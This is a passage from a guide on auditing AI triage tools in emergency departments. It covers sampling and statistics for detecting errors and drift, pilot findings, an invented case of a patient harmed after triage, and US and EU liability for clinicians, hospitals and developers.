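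Outcomes also depend on how the hospital uses its beds. In the German study, the share of emergency patients who went to intensive care rose from 4.9% in 2014 to 10.3% in 2021. The patients were getting older and the pandemic brought in sicker ones, but a hospital can also start admitting patients to intensive care more readily. If it does, more patients will be counted as "undertriaged" even if the nurses and the tool work exactly as before.

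A hospital can reduce these problems by counting treatment given soon after arrival, such as a breathing tube or emergency drugs within an hour, rather than anything that happens during the stay. It should also look for patients who went home and came back within three days or died elsewhere, because they will otherwise appear as successes in the department's own records.

Expert review avoids some of the problems with outcomes because a reviewer can judge what the patient needed on arrival. *A review of triage accuracy and future direction* describes several studies of this kind. Six expert nurses reviewed 1,644 triage decisions from three departments in Pennsylvania and agreed with 58.7% of them. An emergency doctor and a triage researcher agreed with 68.3% of 1,091 decisions in South Africa, and three specialists agreed with 76.9% of 750 decisions in Iran. Reviewers differ too much for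 a hospital to compare its own agreement rate with any of these.

Reviewers know only what the nurse wrote down, and they judge a case more harshly if they know the patient died. The team should therefore give them the complaint, history, vital signs and triage notes, and hide both of the nurse's levels, the AI's recommendation, the reason and everything that happened later. Two people should review each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and the team should report how often the first two agreed. Blinding can't be perfect, because a nurse who has seen the AI recommend "level 3" may write a calmer note.

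It makes sense to combine the two methods, using outcomes to find cases and reviewers to judge them. But reviewers who receive only the records of patients who ended up in intensive care will soon realise it, so the team should mix in records of similar patients who recovered without trouble.

### Why agreed cases matter as much as overrides

An audit of overrides alone cannot find commission errors, because these are wrong recommendations that nurses accepted. Many hospitals would start with the overrides because each one is a visible disagreement.

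Suppose a department with 7,500 visits a month has a 90% agreement rate, which gives 6,750 agreed cases and 750 overrides. The team reviews 100 of each, chosen at random, and finds that the recommendation was wrong in 6 of the agreed cases and 50 of the overrides. Each agreed case in the sample represents 67.5 visits and each override represents 7.5, so nurses accepted about 405 wrong recommendations and overrode about 375. They therefore accepted about 52% of the wrong recommendations. Without this weighting, the sample would give 6 of 56, or 11%.

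The estimate is rough because the agreed sample contains only six wrong recommendations. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%, and three months of samples would narrow that range to about 41% to 63%. If two reviewers each spend five minutes on each of 200 charts a month, the work takes about 33 hours of their combined time. A smaller department could read half as many charts each month, but it would take longer to reach an equally precise estimate.

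Some departments already do part of this work. At the German hospital, auditors review a random 2% of triage assessments two or three times a year to check whether the nurse chose the right flowchart and the right questions within it. Gräff and colleagues report that the results are then discussed with staff individually. A hospital with a similar audit could also collect the recommendation and the first judgement, as long as reviewers see them only after making their own decision.

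### How many patients it takes to notice a rare error

To find the most dangerous errors, the team should search for every critically ill patient and read the charts of all those placed at levels 3 to 5, because a small random sample will often miss them. If 2.5% of patients are critically ill and nurses place 17% of those at levels 3 to 5, a department with 7,500 visits a month has about 188 critically ill patients, including about 32 placed at those levels. A random 2% sample contains 150 charts, and in about half of all months it will include none of the 32.

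It takes much longer to tell whether the rate has changed. For a comparison of two periods, the usual formula for the number of critically ill patients needed in each is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the undertriage rates before and after the change. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of reporting one when nothing has changed. For a rise from 17% to 22%:

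n = 7.85 × (0.1411 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 982

| Rise in undertriage | Critically ill patients in each period | Visits in each period | Time at 250 visits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 17% to 22% | 982 | about 39,300 | 5 months |
| From 17% to 27% | 266 | about 10,600 | 6 weeks |

For a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the five-month wait becomes more than four years. A hospital could shorten the wait by counting every intensive care admission as critical illness. At the German hospital's 2023 rate of 8.6%, it would need only about 11,400 visits in each period, but the measure would be less closely tied to urgency on arrival.

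### What the MedLog pilots found

In the four pilots of MedLog, the logging standard described earlier, most of the findings from the records concerned faults in the models rather than in how clinicians used them.

In Bern, software predicted circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care patients. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the records showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. Patients who later deteriorated had no more alarms in that hour than patients who stayed stable, so these alarms did little to help doctors identify who would deteriorate. The hospital stopped sending alarms during the first hour. Noori and colleagues do not report whether the change affected patients.

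The records also showed a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. Among patients who went into circulatory failure within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when their last lactate test (a blood test for poor circulation) was under two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order tests when they are worried, so it predicted lower risk when there was no recent test. Earlier testing had missed most of the effect because the developers had excluded periods with missing measurements.

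A triage tool that rescores people in the waiting room could make a patient appear to be getting safer when nobody has repeated their vital signs for three hours. An audit team can look for this by plotting the recommended triage level against the age of the latest vital signs.

After an alarm in Bern, the chance of a new lactate test within four hours was 74%, compared with 60% at other times. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or doctors may have independently noticed the same deterioration that triggered the alarms.

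The other pilots show how an overall figure can hide a problem:

- In New York, a model predicted whether patients would miss appointments. It predicted that 31.7% would miss evening appointments, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments were only 0.07% of the records, so the error barely affected the average. The model also ranked patients less well during severe weather.
- In Ho Chi Minh City, a model watched 15 patients for worsening tetanus. At night, 39.8% of its alerts had a probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% by day, perhaps because nursing care disturbed the daytime signals. Alerts also stayed frequent while patients recovered, a stage that the training data hardly covered.
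- In San Diego, a language model answered questions from patients' notes for a report on sepsis care. Repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when the model had to identify an infection.

The San Diego figures measure consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. They are still useful for a triage tool built on a language model, because a patient whose triage level changes between runs is a good candidate for review.

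### Patient groups, drift and updates

The Bern case also shows how hard it is to compare groups. For circulatory failure, the model had an AUC of 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. The hospital tracked this gap over consecutive 18-day periods with a cumulative sum (CUSUM). For each period, this method takes the gap, subtracts its usual value and a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. A small problem that persists will therefore raise the total until it crosses a warning line.

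The gap reached 0.311 in early February 2026, and the total rose briefly to 0.231, above the limit of 0.225. Noori and colleagues think small numbers in some periods caused the spike, which is plausible because only 64 of the 212 patients were women. They had also estimated the usual value from just two periods. A triage department should pool a year of data before comparing most groups, and treat a gap as a reason for a larger review rather than as a finding.

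Drift is any gradual change that makes a tool less accurate, though the tool itself may not have changed. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli insurer and care provider, used a model to predict which patients would need hospital care. In mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test, which staff traced to a new testing kit. A simulation suggested that the kit would have changed few risk scores by much. New blood pressure monitors or a revised list of presenting complaints could cause a similar shift in a triage tool's inputs. A weekly check of those inputs would reveal the shift long before enough patients had been harmed to affect the outcome data.

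Slow changes are easy to miss if each period is compared only with the one before. At the German hospital, the AUC of nurses' triage levels for predicting intensive care fell from 0.858 in 2014 to 0.831 in 2023, but never by more than 0.016 in a year. Gräff and colleagues regard the accuracy as stable. The decline is small but larger than chance would easily explain, and a tool that declined at the same rate would pass every annual review. The audit team should keep the first months after launch as a fixed baseline.

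If the vendor changes the model partway through a month, that month's total mixes two versions, so to compare them the team should count by set-up number rather than by calendar month. Before nurses see the new version, the team can also run it on a few thousand old cases and read every case that crosses the line between levels 2 and 3.

### A review cycle with thresholds

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a method borrowed from manufacturing, which sets statistical limits on the normal range and counts any result outside them as a breach. If a department sees 188 critically ill patients a month and its usual undertriage rate is 17%, it should expect about 32 of them to be assigned to levels 3 to 5. Chance alone would produce a month with 43 or more about once every three or four years, and one with 48 or more very rarely.

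The other thresholds in this table are suggestions for a department of the same size.

| When | What to check | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shift | Visits with no recommendation or missing vital signs | More than 5% | Switch the tool off until the data arrive properly |
| Every week | Share of patients recommended for each level, and the range of each input | Outside the normal range for the season | Look for a change in equipment, software or patients |
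| Every month | Critically ill patients placed at levels 3 to 5 | 43 | Finish reading the charts within a week |
| Every month | The same count | 48 | Suspend the tool unless the charts show another cause |
| Every quarter | Acceptance of wrong recommendations, from the weighted samples | 20 points above the baseline | Review the screen, the workflow and the training |
| Every quarter | Results by age, sex, ethnicity, language and time of day, pooled over a year | A clear gap for any group | Review a larger sample from that group |

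A month with 43 cases gives an earlier warning than the five-month comparison, but weaker evidence. The charts may show that a crowded waiting room or a new group of nurses was responsible. The hospital should also act on a single case if it reveals a fault that will recur, such as heart rates arriving under the wrong patient's name.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Monthly counts can find only the problems that someone has decided to count. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, propose a broader search for ways in which an AI system could fail. They adapted it from a framework by Raji and colleagues, and it has five stages:

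1. **Scoping.** Define what the tool is for, what it should improve and which events must never happen.
2. **Mapping.** Trace the path from the patient's arrival to the final level, and list what could go wrong at each step.
3. **Artifact collection.** Gather the vendor's documents, earlier test results, data and model version.
4. **Testing.** Look for patterns in known errors, compare groups and feed the tool difficult cases.
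5. **Reflection.** Decide whether to continue, restrict, change or withdraw the tool, and when to repeat the audit.

At the mapping stage, the team ranks each possible failure by its severity, its frequency and how easily someone would notice it. A missing blood pressure reading might score 4 out of 4 for severity and 2 for frequency, giving a product of 8. Confusing levels 4 and 5 might score 1 and 4, giving a product of 4, so the missing reading ranks higher. The scores are subjective, and Liu, Glocker and colleagues warn against using them to measure safety or set a cut-off for acceptable risk.

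The testing stage is the most valuable, as an audit of software that detects hip fractures shows. The software was wrong in 2.5% of cases. When the auditors read the errors one by one, they noticed many patients with abnormal bones or joints. Nobody had labelled such patients in the data, so the auditors labelled them and found that the software was wrong in 50% of their cases. No routine comparison by age or sex would have found that group. A triage team reading its undertriaged cases might similarly notice several people on drugs that slow the heart, which can hide the fast heart rate that the tool relies on as a warning sign.

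The more groups a team compares, the more false alarms it will get. If it tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level and the tool treats all of them equally well, the chance of at least one statistically significant difference is about 64%. The team should confirm any pattern in new cases before acting on it, unless waiting would be dangerous.

A hospital that can't change the model can still change how it uses the tool, for example by excluding a group of patients for whom it works badly. If the tool helps everyone else, this can put the excluded patients at a disadvantage, because they get the older, slower service. The audit method comes from a viewpoint article, whose worked example shows that the method can find faults but doesn't show that it prevents harm.

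### Who should audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues leave open who should audit the records because the work needs clinical, statistical and computing skills that few people combine. They favour a joint effort by developers, users and health care managers. The vendor has to take part, since only it can explain some errors, but neither the vendor nor the manager who chose the product should evaluate it.

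*From eminence to evidence to intelligence-based medicine* proposes a separate AI auditor, overseen by a board with no connection to the system under review. The auditor would compare recommendations, decisions and outcomes, and flag suspicious cases for people to review. This could save many hours of reading. But two models trained on similar records may miss the same patients, so people should also read a random sample of the cases that the auditor does not flag.

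A reasonable team for most departments would be an experienced triage nurse, an emergency doctor and a data analyst, reporting to the patient safety committee. The team needs authority as well as skill. *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* recommends deciding in advance who receives each result and who must act on it, so that a breached threshold leads to action and is not just reported.

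Before launch, hospitals also need to set aside time for auditing. *State of the AI* describes a radiology department that started a programme in 2019 to build and use its own algorithms. The department began monitoring the algorithms in earnest only in spring 2024, when the team wrote a separate plan for each one.

### How measurement affects staff

An audit can add to the fear of blame that leads nurses to accept recommendations. When UMass Memorial, a health system in Massachusetts, introduced the triage tool KATE AI, experienced nurses worried about errors and their own liability, according to TechTarget. Managers worked with the nurses' union and assured staff that they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool.

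That promise covers only overrides. This kind of audit also identifies nurses who accepted wrong recommendations. Without the same protection, nurses have a reason to enter a vague first judgement or to change it less often than they should.

Figures for individual nurses are also mostly noise. A nurse who triages 600 patients a month will see about 15 who are critically ill and, at the usual error rate, give two or three of them too low a priority. In a department with a dozen such nurses, chance alone would give about one of them five or more such errors in any month. Nurses who work nights or receive ambulances will also have sicker patients. Ranking nurses by these figures would therefore embarrass a different one each month without identifying the one who needs help.

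People also tend to work more carefully when they know someone is watching, so results from an announced audit week may not reflect the rest of the month. Drawing cases at random from the whole month gives a more accurate picture. Staff can know about the sampling without knowing which cases the team will choose.

Individual results are more useful for teaching. An auditor can show a nurse three patients whose triage level she lowered to match the tool's and ask her why. The department should collect the nurses' answers, because if several give the same one, the fault is probably in the screen or the workflow.

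## Reviewing a case in which a patient was harmed

When a patient is harmed after triage, the hospital has to find out what happened in that case, and the records it gathers may become evidence in court. Suppose the 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain waits three hours at level 3 and then collapses. Surgeons find a ruptured ectopic pregnancy and save her life, but prolonged low blood pressure has permanently damaged her kidneys.

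### Securing the evidence

On the first day, the patient safety lead should stop any automatic deletion of the patient's records and ask the vendor in writing to do the same. The lead needs copies of the chart, the decision record, the audit log, the vendor's log and the register entry for the installed set-up. The vendor should also keep the version of the model used in the case available for the review.

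Some evidence disappears much faster than the logs. Within days, it can be hard to establish how many people were waiting, which beds were free and who phoned whom.

The lead should write down the nurse's account before showing her any logs, since people easily mistake what they have just read for what they remember. The nurse should know how the hospital will use her account before she gives it.

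### Rebuilding what the nurse saw

The reviewer should convert all times to one clock and put events from every source into a single list. For this invented case, it might look like this:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19:03:00 | Monitor measures blood pressure of 92/50 | Monitor |
| 19:04:10 | Nurse enters level 2 | Decision record |
| 19:04:12 | Model runs without a blood pressure and estimates a 4% risk of emergency surgery | Vendor's log |
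| 19:04:13 | Screen shows "Level 3: fast heart rate (120) and abdominal pain" | Decision record |
| 19:04:31 | Nurse changes the level to 3, with the reason "I trusted the tool more than my own judgement" | Decision record |
| 19:07:40 | Blood pressure reaches the chart | Audit log |
| 22:04 | Patient collapses, with no repeat vital signs since triage | Chart |

The chart records the blood pressure at 19:03, when it was measured, so anyone who read only the chart would assume that the software had the reading when it recommended level 3. The nurse had seen 92/50 on the monitor and also assumed that the software had taken it into account. Nothing on the screen showed that it had not.

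### Separating the software, the nurse and the crowd

The reviewer can test each possible cause by asking what would have happened without it.

To test the software, someone reruns the same version with the blood pressure included. The estimated risk rises to 8%, above the 5% threshold, so the program recommends level 2. The model worked as designed, but the connection that supplies it with vital signs was slow, and the set-up allowed the program to recommend a level without a blood pressure.

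The nurse first judged the patient to be level 2, so the patient would probably have stayed there if the software had been off. The nurse also skipped the call that the workflow requires before a patient leaves level 2. To judge how serious this was, the reviewer could show several triage nurses the same information and the same screen, without telling them the outcome. If most of them also accept level 3, the screen is the bigger problem. How often her colleagues skip the call also matters, because if everyone skips it on busy nights, the fact that she did is poor evidence against her.

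To estimate how much crowding contributed to the delay, the reviewer checks how long other level 2 patients waited that evening. If they waited 50 minutes for a doctor, the woman would have waited about that long even at the right level, and the wrong level added roughly 130 minutes. But these causes overlap, so the reviewer cannot assign each one a percentage of the harm. In a quiet department, a doctor might have seen her within half an hour even at level 3, and a second set of vital signs at 20:00 might have exposed the error. A specialist also has to judge whether surgery two hours earlier would have saved her kidneys.

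### Reporting it and telling the patient

The hospital should block recommendations made without a blood pressure reading, without waiting for the full review. It should also tell the vendor at once, since other hospitals may have the same slow connection, and meet any of the reporting duties described earlier that apply.

The patient should hear what is known while the review is still going on. A first explanation might be:

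> You waited too long, and we are sorry. The nurse first gave you level 2, the second most urgent level. A computer program then recommended level 3, and she changed your level to 3. The program did not have your blood pressure, which was low. We don't yet know why the program didn't have it, or whether earlier surgery would have protected your kidneys. We will tell you what we find.

Hospital lawyers may worry that a patient could use an apology or admission of fault in court. Most American states keep expressions of sympathy out of evidence, but fewer protect an admission of fault. In England, a statutory duty of candour requires health care providers to tell patients about serious harm and apologise. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence.

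### Who may have to answer for it

An American patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. Several defendants are possible:

| Who | Legal ground | What a court would ask here |
|---|---|---|
| Triage nurse | Negligence | Would a competent nurse have accepted level 3 after seeing 92/50? |
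| Supervising physician | Negligence in supervision or in the physician's own care | Did the physician know about the patient, or have a duty to check the waiting room? |
| Hospital | Responsibility for its employees' negligence, or its own negligence | Did it test what happens when a vital sign is missing? |
| Developer | Negligence or product liability | Should the program have recommended a level without a blood pressure or a warning? |

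Most nurses are employees, so the hospital is usually liable for their negligence. Many American physicians are independent contractors, but a hospital may still be liable for a contractor's negligence if the patient reasonably believed the physician worked for the hospital.

Claims against developers are harder. American courts have mostly hesitated to apply product liability to clinical software, reasoning that it only advises the clinician, who makes the decision. Federal law can also block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred state-law claims about the safety of a device that had gone through premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims for a device cleared through the easier 510(k) route, which most AI devices take. The federal provision applies only to devices, so a vendor that calls its triage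 tool non-device CDS can't rely on it.

No court appears to have decided a malpractice case about an AI triage recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine*, a 2025 viewpoint by the French emergency physicians Amiot and Potier, describes legal precedents on AI liability in emergency medicine as still emerging. Lawyers therefore have to reason from general principles.

### Right or wrong advice, followed or rejected

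The best-known attempt to do this is *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019). It uses the hypothetical example of an AI that recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The recommended dose may be standard or nonstandard, and it may be right or wrong for her. The physician may follow the recommendation, or reject it and give the other kind of dose.

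| AI's advice | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right | No harm | Harm, liability likely |
| Standard care, wrong | Harm, liability unlikely | No harm |
| Nonstandard care, right | No harm | Harm, liability unlikely |
| Nonstandard care, wrong | Harm, liability likely | No harm |

In both cases where liability is likely, the physician gave nonstandard care that harmed the patient. The AI's advice does not affect the likely liability. In a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the safest legal use of medical AI is to confirm what a physician would do anyway. Using AI only this way wastes much of its value, because its advice is sometimes better than standard care.

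The grid is harder to apply to triage because competent nurses can give the same patient different levels. If experts testify that any competent nurse would have put the woman at level 2, the software's advice was nonstandard and wrong, and the nurse who followed it is exposed to liability. If they accept that some would have left her at level 3, the nurse gave standard care and has a good defence.

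Price and colleagues predicted, in a passage quoted by HealthExec, that relying on AI to depart from standard care would become a defence well before physicians became liable for rejecting AI advice. Courts have confirmed neither development, and in an interview with Medical Economics (2025), Gerke still recommended using AI as confirmation. There is now evidence on how potential jurors view physicians' decisions to follow or reject AI advice.

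### How jurors judge clinicians who follow or reject AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, used the chemotherapy example in an experiment. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and kept 1,356 after excluding, among others, those who failed comprehension checks. Each person read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision.

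Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts lean heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. Higher ratings mean a more reasonable decision. (The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07.)

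| AI's advice and physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, later study | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group rated the physician who rejected advice to give standard care as the least reasonable, as expected from the grid. In the middle rows, surprisingly, no group rated rejecting nonstandard advice clearly better than accepting it, even though a physician who rejects it gives standard care and should be safer. The first American sample rated rejecting it slightly worse.

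Tacconelli and colleagues call the two middle ratings statistically equivalent. Their test counted any difference under half a standard deviation as equivalent, about 0.8 points for the American adults, so the ratings could still differ by enough to affect a close case. Because the patient was always harmed, the physicians who accepted advice had followed wrong advice, and those who rejected it had rejected correct advice. Jurors may simply find the first mistake easier to forgive.

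A study of radiologists points the same way. Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions, which varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. For the brain bleed, the shares siding with the patient included:

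| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | nearly 75% |

A nurse who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to agree with the software. A hospital can weaken that incentive by auditing the tool, because the hospital's lawyers can then show a jury how often the recommendations are wrong. However, none of these experiments involved triage or nurses. Participants read a short summary alone, without hearing competing experts or deliberating as real jurors do. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial.

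### How audit logs reach the courtroom

American patients can obtain their charts without suing, but a lawyer who wants the audit log usually has to request it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The request should name each log, including the vendor's, because a hospital asked only for "the medical record" may leave them out. Hospitals sometimes object that logs are irrelevant or burdensome to produce. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to produce the audit log for the period just after a patient's operation because it could bear directly on his care.

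Lawyers use these logs to check the written chart against what staff did. They may find that someone rewrote a note after the patient collapsed, or that a doctor who recalls reviewing the chart never opened it. In the woman's case, both sides would argue about the 18 seconds between the recommendation and the change to level 3. Her lawyer might say that was too short for real thought, and the nurse's lawyer might reply that it was plenty of time to read one sentence.

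A hospital that loses the logs can end up worse off than one with damaging logs. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order measures to make up for the loss of electronic evidence that a party should have kept for a lawsuit. If the party destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to presume that it was unfavourable to that party. State courts hear most malpractice cases and have their own versions of these rules.

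The hospital's review may have more protection than the logs. If a hospital prepares an analysis for a patient safety organisation and reports it there, federal law generally keeps that analysis out of lawsuits. The original records don't become confidential just because the hospital sends copies to the organisation.

### When a recorded override protects the nurse

The 71-year-old man with lung disease went to intensive care after his nurse overrode the software's level 2. An expert witness could defend her decision using her first judgement, the charge nurse's opinion and the note about his clinic card. Without that evidence, her case would resemble that of the radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI.

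Some evidence suggests that the first judgement itself helps. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered the same missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. According to the abstract, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient in the first version and 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second.

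The second radiologist looked twice and also judged independently, so the benefit may come only from looking twice. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether double reading would help when the AI also misses the problem.

The same field can be used against a nurse who changes her mind. The woman's lawyer could argue that the nurse recognised the danger, wrote down level 2 and then gave way to a computer. None of these experiments tested how jurors would see that. But without that entry, the nurse could not show that the software had changed her decision.

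### Europe's new product liability rules

In the EU, the woman would soon have a stronger claim against the developer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product could foreseeably interact with others connected to it, which would include a record system that delivers blood pressure readings late.

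She would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and to present it in an understandable form. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose that evidence
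- the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. A mistake by the nurse does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although national law may let the developer recover part of the money from the hospital. A hospital that builds its own tool, or substantially modifies a vendor's tool without the vendor's control, can count as the manufacturer.

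Patients have three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their rights normally end after 10 years, which is another reason to keep decision records far longer than six months.

Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and some will be late. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4. Sweden's proposed law would take effect on January 1, 2027, and parliament scheduled the vote for November 25, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Until a country has put the directive into law, a patient there generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.

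The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, so many triage tools already in use will stay under the old law. The rules also don't cover negligence by nurses and hospitals, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to help with such claims but withdrew it in 2025. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), members of the European Parliament were still arguing in October 2026 about whether to bring it back.

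### Who should bear the blame

Many clinicians expect to take the blame regardless of the law. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that "it's still going to be the doctor", because the doctor is supposed to oversee the system. Radiologists were more divided in a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, where 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

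Blaming the triage nurse may be unfair because she did not choose the software, set its thresholds, build the slow connection or decide how many people would work that evening. Hospital policy can also take away the time she needs to check the software's output. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half of the alerts from his hospital's monitoring team are false, but that staff must evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk.

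The case for holding the nurse responsible is that only she could see both the patient and the recommendation. If following the software were a complete excuse, nobody at the bedside would have a legal reason to question it. Patients also need someone who is accountable to them. Alister Martin, an emergency physician in Boston, says in *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* (Glauser, 2025) that people can demand accountability from doctors and hospitals when humans make mistakes, but that it is unclear who would be accountable for an AI model's mistakes.

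Each argument is right about part of the case. The nurse should answer for accepting level 3 when the monitor showed a blood pressure of 92/50, and for skipping the call. She should not answer for the screen hiding the fact that a reading was missing, or for the three hours in which nobody had time to repeat the vital signs. Those were failures of the hospital and the vendor. They could have found the problem with the screen in testing, and the hospital could have scheduled enough staff to repeat the vital signs.

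An employed nurse often has less to fear from damages, which her employer usually pays, than from discipline. A licensing board can suspend her, but it has no authority over the software. A board or manager who sees only the final triage level will probably blame her for the whole delay, so she should be able to use the full decision record in her defence.

Contracts can also shift the cost. Digital Diagnostics, which sells an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, accepts liability for injuries arising from its product. A hospital buying a triage tool should ask for the same, and should be wary of a vendor that advertises the accuracy of its recommendations but wants the hospital to cover every claim resulting from them.
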